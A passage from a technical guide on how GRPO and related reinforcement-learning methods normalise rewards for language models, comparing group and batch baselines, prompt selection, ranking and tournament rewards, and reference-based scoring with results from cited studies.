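The filter keeps a group only when it contains a 9, which usually puts the 4 below the group's mean. Training therefore stops favouring the 4 but still penalises it less than the 2. A fixed baseline can't produce this change because it doesn't alter the average update. However, if only one in 1,000 proposals were a 9, the filter would keep 0.4% of groups, and the model would learn almost nothing from the prompt.

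### Choosing prompts before sampling

A developer can avoid much of the wasted sampling by predicting which prompts will produce mixed groups. Singh and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate the model's chance of success on a prompt from the model's internal state after processing it. At each step, the predictor scored 24 candidate prompts, and training used the six with predicted success nearest 50%, plus two chosen at random. Scoring took computing time but didn't require generating any tokens.

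With equal numbers of generated tokens, using the predictor to choose eight of 24 candidate prompts raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. With equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5. Choosing eight of the same 24 at random didn't help, so the gain came from the predictor's choice of prompts.

Selection helped significantly in four of the five settings where the candidates' average predicted success was below 50%, and in none of the seven others. Choosing candidates near 50% moves training toward easier prompts when most candidates are too hard, and toward harder ones when most are easy. Singh and colleagues tested this by aiming for 25% predicted success on the two models that had gained, and the gain disappeared.

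More mixed groups alone didn't explain the improvement. At the standard learning rate, selection increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some. Selection also mostly made accuracy improve sooner. On Qwen3-0.6B, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training continued to twice the token budget. GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the selection method on both models.

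Prompt selection can work with graded rewards if the predictor estimates the chance of reaching the bar. An average score isn't enough, because a prompt that averages 4.5 might produce only 4s and 5s. Even if each proposal on a selected prompt has a 50% chance of passing, about 6% of groups of four will contain no success, so the developer still needs a gate or a best-reward filter.

### Repairing a failed group

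Another option is to add a success to a failed group. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) replaces one wrong response with a correct one that the model wrote earlier for the same prompt. This helps when a model has temporarily lost an ability, but not when it has never solved the prompt.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead create a successful sample for a group that has none. They trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. If the model chose wrongly in every assessment in a group, it rewrote one of them using a rubric and notes on which points that assessment had missed or got wrong. The instructions didn't reveal the right choice or say that the first choice was wrong.

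The new assessment replaced the old one if its choice was correct; otherwise the group stayed as it was. Training then treated the new assessment as an answer to the original prompt, which didn't include the rubric, so that the model would learn to write such assessments without it.

Removing this repair from the full method lowered a 12-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks from 70.3 to 69.3. More than half of the drop came from one benchmark, RewardBench 2. Success is also a weak test in this task because it has only two choices, so a rewrite can be right by chance.

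Li and colleagues give every wrong choice a reward of 0, however good its critique, so an unrepaired group normally has no effect on the model. But a response in an invalid format gets −1. A group with one invalid response and three wrong choices therefore has a mean reward of −0.25, which gives each wrong choice an advantage of +0.25. The repair doesn't cover this case because it requires every response in the group to have a valid format.

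Developers can adapt the method to graded rewards by accepting a rewrite only if it reaches the bar. Suppose the model uses the expert's comments to revise the proposal that scored 4, and the new version scores 7. The group's scores become 2, 2, 3 and 7, and only the 7 gets a positive advantage. If the revision scores only 5, the developer should discard the group, because keeping the original scores would still reinforce the proposal that scored 4.

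## Removing the division or widening the comparison

Gates, floors and filters all require a threshold for an acceptable response. A developer without one can still change how GRPO normalizes rewards, either by not dividing by the group's standard deviation or by comparing each response with more than its own group. With the first change, training still reinforces a poor group's best response, but less strongly than a real success. The second can stop training from reinforcing that response, but only in some batches.

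### Centring without dividing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, instead subtracts the mean of the other responses in the group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

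The two methods' advantages therefore differ only by a constant factor, 4/3 in a group of four, which a developer can cancel by adjusting the learning rate. Lambert notes that RLOO and GRPO-style training also tend to differ in how they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip.

Without division by the standard deviation, the 4 in the poor group has an advantage of +1.25 and the 9 in the mixed group has +5, so the 4 is reinforced 25% as strongly as the 9 instead of 88%. Advantages now reflect the size of score differences within a group, but they still don't reflect the group's overall quality. The 4's advantage is therefore still positive and equal to that of the 9 in the good group.

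Removing the division also makes the reward's scale matter. If a developer mixes research proposals scored from 1 to 10 with mathematics problems scored 0 or 1, the 9 in the mixed group gets +5, while a lone correct answer among four gets +0.75. GRPO's division puts both on a similar scale, so a developer who removes it has to rescale the rewards by hand.

Dr. GRPO removes a second division. GRPO averages each response's loss over its tokens, so each token in a 2,000-token failure gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in a 500-token failure. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches models to write longer wrong answers. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with pass/fail rewards. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter at test time while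 maintaining reasoning performance.

That experiment removed both divisions at once, and the effect on length most likely comes from no longer dividing by length. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO doesn't reinforce failed responses, so the result is weak evidence about poor groups.

### What the division does to the objective

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what the division does when rewards are pass/fail. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct. Let $u$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $v$ the average over the wrong ones. The group's rewards have a standard deviation $\sigma$, with $\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$. Each correct response has an advantage of $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each wrong one $-(k/G)/\sigma$, so the group's update is

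$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}\,u \;-\; \left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)\cdot\frac{k/G}{\sigma}\,v \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}\,(u-v) \;=\; \sigma\,(u-v).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the *group-standard-deviation identity*. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. The direction stays the same for any one group, so the division only changes how much weight each group gets.

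The identity implies that evenly split groups have the largest multiplier with or without the division, though the division narrows the gap. In a group of 16 with one success, the multiplier is 48% of an even split's under GRPO and 23% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO is often described differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts the model solves half the time. A lone success gets a large advantage, but the failures beside it get small ones. In a group of four, the average size of an advantage is 0.87 with one success and 1 with two.

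Across many groups, this reweighting changes what training maximizes. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, centring alone gives an average update in the direction of $\nabla p$, so training raises the average success rate. In very large groups the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

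GRPO then maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Under this objective, raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%, whereas the two gains would count the same if the objective were the average success rate.

To see how much this matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated how the total update would divide among the problems if groups were very large.

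| Problems the model solves | Share of update without the division | Share with the division |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% or more than 90% of the time | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 40% to 60% of the time | 22.8% | 17.5% |

Groups used in practice are smaller than the large-group formula assumes, and very easy or hard prompts often produce groups in which every sample gets the same reward, so they contribute no update. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, groups of eight produce on average only 54% of the update that the formula predicts. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the update only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

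The same simulation suggests that the division can help with hard prompts. It used 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable number in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from step size. Since $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5, removing the division makes each update at most half as large at the same learning rate.

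All of this applies to pass/fail rewards, where the spread of an informative group can't be very small. Li and colleagues calculate that in groups of eight, the largest possible spread at a given list position is 1.51 times the smallest. In groups of four, the same formula gives 1.15, so removing the division changes little beyond the overall step size. Graded rewards have no such limit. The mixed group's standard deviation is 67 times the near-tie's, so the division raises the near-tie's influence relative to the mixed group by the same factor.

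### Tests with graded rewards

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models to follow instructions, write and give advice on decisions. Their reward, between 0 and 1, combined a rubric score, a judge model's overall score and automatic checks of explicit requirements such as length. They replaced the division with a fixed multiplier:

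$$A_i = 6\,\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

GRPO would give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, namely −1.22, 0 and +1.22. With the fixed multiplier, the first group gets −3, 0 and +3 and the second gets −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

Weng and colleagues compared the two formulas on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The runs looked alike at first, but the one without the division later improved faster and peaked higher, both on the training reward and on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. They present this comparison as a diagnostic and show only training curves, and they used a weaker judge than in their main experiments. In the main experiments, four models trained without the division all improved (Qwen3-4B's average score across five benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 60.1), but none was also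 trained with the division for comparison.

Another of their measurements shows why small gaps should produce small updates. They took 100 prompts with explicit requirements, kept the same 16 responses to each and scored them ten times. A response's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time without the automatic checks and 11.8% of the time with them. Responses near the group's mean are the most likely to change sign, and in a closely scored group that can be most of them. Without the division, these accidental signs have little effect on the update, whereas GRPO scales the advantages up to the same typical size as in any other group.

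The recommender study by Li and colleagues gives less support for removing the division. It compared dividing by the spread of rewards within the group with dividing by the spread across the whole batch of 384 lists, subtracting the group's mean in both cases. The table shows a 2-billion-parameter model's recall, which is the share of the titles suggested by forum users that appeared in its list of 20.

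| A title earns a reward for | Group's spread | Batch's spread |
|---|---|---|
| A match with one randomly chosen user | 21.13% | 20.93% |
| The share of users who suggested it | 22.53% | 21.95% |
| A match with any user | 22.53% | 21.84% |

Only the reward in the second row is fractional, and so open to the 40-fold amplification described earlier. Dividing by the group's spread still gave the better result, by 0.58 points. Hits are rare in this task, so the extra weight on groups with little spread may have helped, as it does for hard prompts in Bay and Yearick's simulation. On larger models, dividing by the spread or not made no difference for the reward in the third row.

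The run that diverged with this reward trained Llama-3.2-3B. After about 850 steps of dividing by the group's spread, its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Unlike the successful run, it did not control the length of the lists, so the difference between the models may not explain the failure. Dividing by the spread seems risky with graded rewards because it can make a run diverge, though it can also speed up learning where successes are rare.

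### Comparing with the whole batch

Another possible baseline is the mean reward of the whole batch, which contains groups for many prompts. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If a batch consists of the poor, good and mixed groups, its mean is 4.83 and its standard deviation is 2.79.

| Group | Rewards | Reward minus batch mean | Advantage |
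|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2, 2, 3, 4 | −2.83, −2.83, −1.83, −0.83 | −1.01, −1.01, −0.66, −0.30 |
| Good | 7, 7, 8, 9 | +2.17, +2.17, +3.17, +4.17 | +0.78, +0.78, +1.13, +1.49 |
| Mixed | 2, 2, 3, 9 | −2.83, −2.83, −1.83, +4.17 | −1.01, −1.01, −0.66, +1.49 |

Every failing proposal now has a negative advantage, and every acceptable one has a positive advantage. A 9 gets the same advantage in the good group as in the mixed group. The absolute level of the scores matters again, and the developer didn't have to choose a passing threshold.

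This protection depends on what else is in the batch. Without the good group, the batch mean is 3.38, and the 4 in the poor group is 0.63 above it. If every proposal in the batch fails, training still reinforces the best of them, as it would in a single poor group. This is most likely early in training, when a developer most needs the protection. Later, when nearly every proposal passes, the batch mean rises above the bar, and training discourages acceptable proposals that score below the mean.

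Using the batch mean as the baseline also mixes the difficulty of a prompt with the quality of the response. In the example, 58% of the reward variance comes from differences between the three groups' averages, which mostly reflect the prompts. The good group's 7s get a positive advantage although they are the worst responses to their prompt. The shift shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out over many samples, as it does for any baseline that doesn't depend on the response, but it makes each update noisier. On easy prompts, the batch mean acts as a low baseline, which made a policy settle too early in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues. It acts as a high baseline on hard prompts, which encourages the model to try other responses.

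Hu and colleagues also offer a version that subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. They recommend it for tool use and other complex tasks, where a large share of attempts is uninformative. In the example, the 4 in the poor group gets +0.69 and the 9 in the mixed group gets +2.76, so this version behaves like Dr. GRPO. They object to GRPO partly because it rewards a response for scoring higher than other responses to the same prompt rather than for being good in general, but this version does the same.

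Their results for the two versions are as follows:

| Task | GRPO | Batch mean | Group mean, batch spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, scored by a reward model in training | 46.8 | 46.7 | |
| Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 | |
| Mathematics with Python tools | 22.6 | | 24.1 |

In the chat experiment, the batch-mean run matched GRPO's score, which is a good result given that it sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four. The largest gain was on the logic puzzles, and most of it came from puzzles that were too hard for GRPO. In the tool-use experiment, the new method also used a different KL penalty, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from the change of spread.

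Hu and colleagues' most dramatic comparison is hard to interpret. They trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems and 0% on the new ones, while the batch-mean method reached 71.0% and 2.5%. Within 16 attempts, the batch-mean model solved 40.0% of the new problems and the GRPO model 0.4%. That 40.0% is the highest figure possible with an average of 2.5% per attempt, and it requires that the model never solved any problem twice. The experiment suggests that GRPO memorised the training problems more than the batch-mean method did, but the exact figures are uncertain.

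To support using the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's, they also cite ScaleRL, a study of reinforcement-learning methods that compared the two in experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours. It found that the batch's standard deviation gave slightly better efficiency and final performance.

### Comparing with the model's own average

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO) draws its baseline from earlier attempts at the same prompt. It samples one response at a time and keeps a running average $\hat v$ of the rewards for each prompt:

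$$A = r - \hat v_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r - \hat v_{\text{old}}).$$

The rate $\eta$ is larger when the model has changed a lot since it last saw the prompt, so that old results count for less. The advantage uses the average from before the current response as its baseline, so the baseline doesn't depend on that response.

If the running average for the harder research prompt matches the long-run average of 3.4 assumed earlier, a proposal that scores 3 gets −0.4, but one that scores 4 gets +0.6. The running average estimates the model's usual score more precisely, but because the model usually fails, a poor proposal can still score above it.

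A running average also lags behind the model. If the model starts writing only 4s and $\eta$ is 0.1, the first sample gets +0.6 and the eleventh still gets +0.21. GRPO would give each sample in a group of four 4s an advantage of zero. The lag can also help. If the model slips back to writing only 3s, SPO penalises them, while GRPO again gives an advantage of zero.

SPO then subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which brings other prompts back into the comparison. If the mean advantage is −0.6, the proposal with −0.4 ends up at +0.2 before the division. Training then reinforces it because it fell short of its running average by less than the batch's responses did on average.

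With pass/fail rewards, SPO beat GRPO by 3.4 percentage points on average across five hard mathematics benchmarks. The model, Qwen3-8B, had access to Python and was scored on the accuracy of its majority answer among 32 attempts. SPO doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group, which made training 4.35 times faster in a simulation of agents whose tasks vary in length. SPO also favours prompts that the model solves about half the time, so its gains don't come from the baseline alone. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses the same running average for rewards between −1 and +1, and *SPO++* (2026) adapts it to agents by fixing the baseline when an attempt begins.

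PPO's critic estimates the same quantity without needing earlier attempts at the prompt. But a perfect critic would also predict 3.4 for the hard prompt and give the 4 an advantage of +0.6. A critic that hasn't yet learned to tell hard prompts from easy ones would predict roughly the overall average, so it would behave like the batch mean. In Hu and colleagues' tool-use experiment, PPO scored 21.9, slightly below GRPO.

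A running average or a critic can still help a developer who has a bar, because it combines well with CoRPO's floor. The baseline would be $\max(6, \hat v)$, which doesn't depend on the current response. Dividing by the batch's spread instead of the group's avoids the huge advantages that a floor produces when the group's spread is small. With the spread of 2.79 from the example, the poor group would get advantages of −1.43, −1.43, −1.07 and −0.72.

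The developer should not subtract the batch's mean advantage afterwards. With a floor, that mean is often well below zero, so subtracting it would raise every advantage and could give some failures positive advantages again.

### Choosing a variant

The next table shows whether each method keeps the level of rewards and the size of differences between them. A method keeps the level if good responses get higher advantages than poor ones, even when they come from different groups. It keeps the size of differences if a large gap in reward produces a larger gap in advantage than a small one does.

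| Method | Baseline | Divides by spread of | Advantage of the 4 in the poor group | Keeps the level? | Keeps the size of differences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | Group | +1.51 | No | No |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Nothing | +1.25 | No | Yes |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | Nothing | +1.67 | No | Yes |
| REINFORCE++ with group mean | Group mean | Batch | +0.69 | No | Yes, within a batch |
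| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch | −0.30 | Only relative to the batch | Yes, within a batch |
| SPO | Running average for the prompt | Batch | Usually positive if the average is below 4 | No | Yes, within a batch |
| PPO | Critic's prediction | Usually batch | Usually positive if the prediction is below 4 | No | Yes, within a batch |

For graded rewards, a sensible default is to remove the division or to divide by the batch's spread instead of the group's, especially when a noisy judge gives similar scores. If the developer has a minimum acceptable reward, they should also use a gate, a floor or a best-reward filter, because these changes to the normalization don't enforce a minimum.

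Most of these methods are available as settings in TRL and verl. The setting names below come from the libraries' 2025 releases and may differ in other versions.

| Method | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | `scale_rewards="group"` | `algorithm.adv_estimator=grpo` |
| GRPO without the standard-deviation division | `scale_rewards="none"` | `algorithm.adv_estimator=grpo` and `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
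| Group mean, batch spread | `scale_rewards="batch"` | `algorithm.adv_estimator=reinforce_plus_plus_baseline` |
| RLOO | `RLOOTrainer` | `algorithm.adv_estimator=rloo` |
| Batch mean and spread | No single setting | `algorithm.adv_estimator=reinforce_plus_plus` |
| PPO with a critic | `PPOTrainer` | `algorithm.adv_estimator=gae` |

Full Dr. GRPO also needs the change to how the loss treats length, which is `loss_type="dr_grpo"` in TRL and `actor_rollout_ref.actor.loss_agg_mode=seq-mean-token-sum-norm` in verl.

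## Rewarding research and other judged work

No program can check whether a research proposal, report, travel plan or essay is good. Someone has to judge it, so the standard is a matter of opinion, and on a hard prompt the model may write nothing that meets it. In this kind of work, poor groups are likely and the evidence that a group is poor is weak.

### Training a model to write research plans

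*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to teach the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. The training data came from published papers. For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal and a list of requirements for a good plan, and a second model cut the list to ten. The run on machine-learning research used 6,872 goals.

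A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans. The grader had the list of requirements and the model in training did not, which made grading easier than writing. For each requirement, the grader noted whether the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or overlooking a flaw. The plan met the requirement only if it broke none of them. The reward was

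$$r = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements listed}} - \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty was 1 for a plan that ran over 750 words or lacked the required tags, and 0 otherwise.

Goel and colleagues sampled eight plans per goal and used no KL penalty. They most likely used the standard GRPO advantage, since they describe GRPO as normalizing rewards within the group and they trained with verl. Under that formula, a plan that meets three requirements while the other seven meet two each gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a plan that meets all ten while the others meet nine each.

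### How the bar depends on the grader

Whether groups like these count as poor depends on who grades them. Goel and colleagues had three frontier models grade plans for recent preprints. By the models' grades, the starting model's plans met 32% of the requirements in computer science and 14% in mathematics. If each plan had an independent 30% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, about 68% of groups of eight would contain no plan that met at least six.

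Human experts graded the starting model's machine-learning plans far more generously, judging that they met 74% of the requirements and giving them an average score of 7.31 out of 10. With a threshold of 6 on the experts' scale, poor groups would probably be uncommon.

The difference in subject can't explain most of this gap, because the experts and the model judges also graded some of the same plans. The judges agreed at least 89% of the time when the experts said a plan failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said it met one. The experts tended to give credit for addressing a requirement, even imperfectly.

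The grader used in training applied yet another standard. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run locally were often too lenient as graders, so they told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. A developer who changes the grader or its instructions therefore has to set the threshold again.

### What a preference over the starting model shows

To test the result, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and starting models for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They found its plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but rated them less feasible in most comparisons and slightly less clear about how to carry them out.

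A preference like this shows that the model improved, but not that its plans are good. A model whose plans went from scoring 2 to scoring 4 could win every comparison without reaching the threshold of 6.

The experts in this study also gave absolute scores, which rose on average from 7.31 before training to 7.89 after. On their scale, an 8 is a clear plan that has only minor mistakes and that a researcher could mostly follow, so the plans were decent even before training. The study compared the trained model only with its starting point, so it doesn't show whether a gate or a floor would have produced better plans.

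### Starting from weak plans

Smaller models produce more poor groups. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write research plans. They drew each question from a paper's goal and background, and the grading criteria mostly from its method and experiments. A model could infer only 3.7% of the criteria from the question alone, compared with 31% in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning dataset. This makes it harder to earn rewards by rephrasing the question.

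They trained with GRPO, again standardizing rewards within groups of eight. They also tried *self-distillation*, in which the model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself. Only the copy sees the grading criteria. The table shows the average score out of 100 across five tests.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 29.7 | 33.7 |
| GRPO only | 22.5 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
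| Self-distillation only | 25.3 | 32.1 | 35.8 |
| GRPO, then self-distillation | 25.8 | 33.8 | 37.3 |
| Self-distillation, then GRPO | 27.8 | 34.8 | 38.6 |

GRPO alone barely helped the smallest model. Wang and colleagues explain that when all the early plans are weak, the differences between their rewards are mostly noise, and GRPO trains on that noise. The best evidence is the comparison between the last two rows, which used the same number of self-distillation steps and the same number of GRPO steps, but in opposite orders. Starting with self-distillation worked better at every size, most clearly for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which wrote the weakest plans. But nobody measured the noise, and the result may partly reflect a benefit of ending with GRPO.

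The same experiments show that a preferred plan can still be poor in absolute terms. On the machine-learning test set from Goel and colleagues, plans from the fully trained 1.7-billion-parameter model met only 8.4% of the requirements, according to a strict grader. A panel of model judges still preferred them to the starting model's plans 68.2% of the time.

That preference was also lower than before the GRPO stage (73.6%), although GRPO raised the share of requirements met from 6.8% to 8.4%. The judges found the plans more original after GRPO but less sound. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing longer plans to match more criteria.

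### The case for ranking

If absolute scores are this unreliable, a developer could instead ask the judge only which response is better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *ArenaRL*. They say that as a model improves, its responses become more alike and a judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When they scored one group repeatedly, the judge's scores for a single response varied about as much as the scores of different responses did. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then amplifies the noise, as in the near-tie.

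ArenaRL has a judge compare two responses at a time, in both orders to cancel any preference for the one shown first. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues tested tournaments that need fewer. In the best of these, each response is first compared with a reference response, which the current model generates by always choosing its most likely next token. The results determine the seeding for a knockout tournament, and the whole procedure takes 30 comparisons. In tests with groups of eight, it trained a model almost as well as comparing every pair did.

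The response's place in the ranking, counted from 0 for the winner, becomes its reward:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}.$$

GRPO's usual formula then turns these rewards into advantages. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter agents this way and measured how often judges preferred the agents' answers to those of strong commercial models.

| Method | Travel planning | Research reports | Research prompts with a valid answer |
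|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with absolute scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

These gains are large, but they don't come from ranking alone. The ArenaRL judge also read each agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for the GRPO runs scored only the final answer. The win rates for research reports cover only valid answers, so the GRPO figure is based on 17 of the 100 prompts. One of the two judges in the final test was also the judge in training.

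*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on research reports by a 7-billion-parameter model. A judge picks the winners within small sets of responses, the winners earn points and advance, and the tournament repeats several times with new draws. The method then rescales the points into a reward of 1 for the best response in the group and 0 for the worst. A response earns a separate point for correct format.

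| Method | Score after the second pass through the data |
|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score per report | 32.1 |
| GRPO, scores for each rubric item | 41.2 |
| Comparing every pair | 50.6 |
| GDPO, absolute scores normalized separately | 50.7 |
| Tournaments, worst of ten settings | 46.0 |
| Tournaments, best of ten settings | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues report that tournaments gain 4.52 points over the strongest alternative, but that figure compares them with judging every pair. GDPO scored slightly higher than judging every pair, so the gain over the strongest alternative is 4.38. Each result comes from one training run, and picking the best of ten settings favours the tournaments. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only about one point above GDPO, and four of them scored below GDPO. Absolute scores can therefore work nearly as well if the developer normalizes them carefully. They are also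 faster to collect. Runs with absolute scores took about 11 hours on average to finish the first pass, while runs with one to four tournaments per group took 60 to 73.

### What a ranking throws away

When responses are ranked within a group, one always comes first, however poor they all are. Under the ArenaRL formula, the advantages in any group of four are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the top response gets +1.34 whether it scored 4 in the poor group or 9 in the good group.

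In the mixed group, ranking makes the problem worse. With scores of 2, 2, 3 and 9, ordinary GRPO gives the 3 an advantage of −0.34. Ranking places the 3 second, which raises its advantage to +0.45. Ranking always reinforces the top half of a group, even if only one response is any good.

A developer can't repair this afterwards from the ranks alone and needs a separate judgement of absolute quality. A filter on each group's best reward would keep every group, because the winner always gets 1. A reward floor wouldn't correspond to a fixed level of quality either, because a reward of 0.67 only means that a sample came second out of four.

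However, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which ranking poor responses led to good ones. They applied ArenaRL directly to a general model with no training on travel planning. On one task, searching for places, the model's win rate against a strong commercial model rose from 0% to 71% in 160 steps. Most early groups were presumably poor by that standard, and reinforcing their winners evidently didn't stop the model from improving. But this was a single run, on a task where better searches probably lead step by step to good answers, and it wasn't compared with a run that used a gate or a floor.

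The argument for ranking is strongest when all the proposals are acceptable, which is also when ranking does the least harm, because any winner will be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with scores that bunch near the top of the scale, where a ranking can pick out differences that the scores miss.

### Why win rates within a group cannot rise

The simplest way to turn comparisons into rewards is a win rate, the share of the other responses in the group that a response beats. Let $w_i$ be the win rate of response $i$. Each pair of responses produces exactly one win (or half a win each for a tie), so a group has $G(G-1)/2$ wins to share out and

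$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\cdot\frac{G(G-1)}{2} = \frac{G}{2}.$$

The average win rate is therefore always one half, whether the model improves, stays the same or gets worse. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues use a separate test, rather than their tournament rewards, to judge whether training has converged.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO does with such rewards. For a response $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be its expected reward and $\text{ext}(y)$ the expected total reward of the others in its group. An update that raises the group's average reward must weight each response by $\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)$, because changing one response also changes the rewards of the others. GRPO without the standard-deviation division instead uses

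$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y).$$

With an ordinary reward, the others' scores don't depend on $y$, so $\text{ext}(y)$ is a constant and makes no difference on average. With win rates, every win for one response is a loss for another, so $\text{ext}(y) = G/2 - \text{own}(y)$. The weight for raising the group's average is then $G/2$ for every response, which gives no update at all. GRPO's weight becomes

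$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(y) - \text{a constant}.$$

GRPO thus trains on win rates, whose average it cannot change, and gives them $G/(G-1)$ times the weight of an ordinary reward. This matters when a developer adds win rates to another reward. In a group of four, an ordinary reward loses a quarter of its advantage because the group's mean includes the response's own reward. The mean win rate is always one half, so win rates lose nothing and count a third more than the developer intended. In a group of eight, they count a seventh more.

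A model can still improve despite this. Each update favours responses that beat the current model's usual ones, and as the model gets better, so do the responses it has to beat. But there is no fixed standard, so if a judge prefers detailed plans to brief ones, brief ones to bold ones, and bold ones to detailed ones, training could cycle between the three. Gao and colleagues show that for rewards of this kind, GRPO's update needn't be the gradient of any objective. Their experiments used other rewards, for diversity and for matching the spread of answers in opinion surveys, so the result on win rates is purely mathematical.

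They also propose a corrected method, Team-GRPO, which restores the missing weight on the other responses. It suits rewards that a group can raise together, such as diversity. If the reward were win rates alone, it would produce no update on average, because the group as a whole cannot raise them.

### Comparing with an outside reference

A comparison can keep an absolute meaning if each response is compared with a fixed one from outside the group, such as a report written in advance by another model. ArenaRL's reference response doesn't qualify, because the current model writes it and it changes during training.

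In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search the web and write research reports, and reached this design after two failures. At first a judge saw one report at a time and marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met. About half of the reports scored close to the maximum, so the scores hardly separated good reports from poor ones.

They then had a stronger teacher model write a report for each question and gave the agent 1 for a better report, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. This standard was absolute, but too high for the early agent, which lost nearly every time. In almost every group, all the rewards were 0, so the group gave no training signal.

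Their final design measures how close the agent comes. The judge reads the agent's report and the reference report together and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If $J$ is a report's weighted total, the comparison score is

$$\frac{J_{\text{agent}}}{J_{\text{agent}} + J_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. Xie and colleagues turn the score into five reward levels. The middle column of the table shows each score range as the agent's total as a share of the reference's.

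| Comparison score | Agent's total as a share of the reference's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

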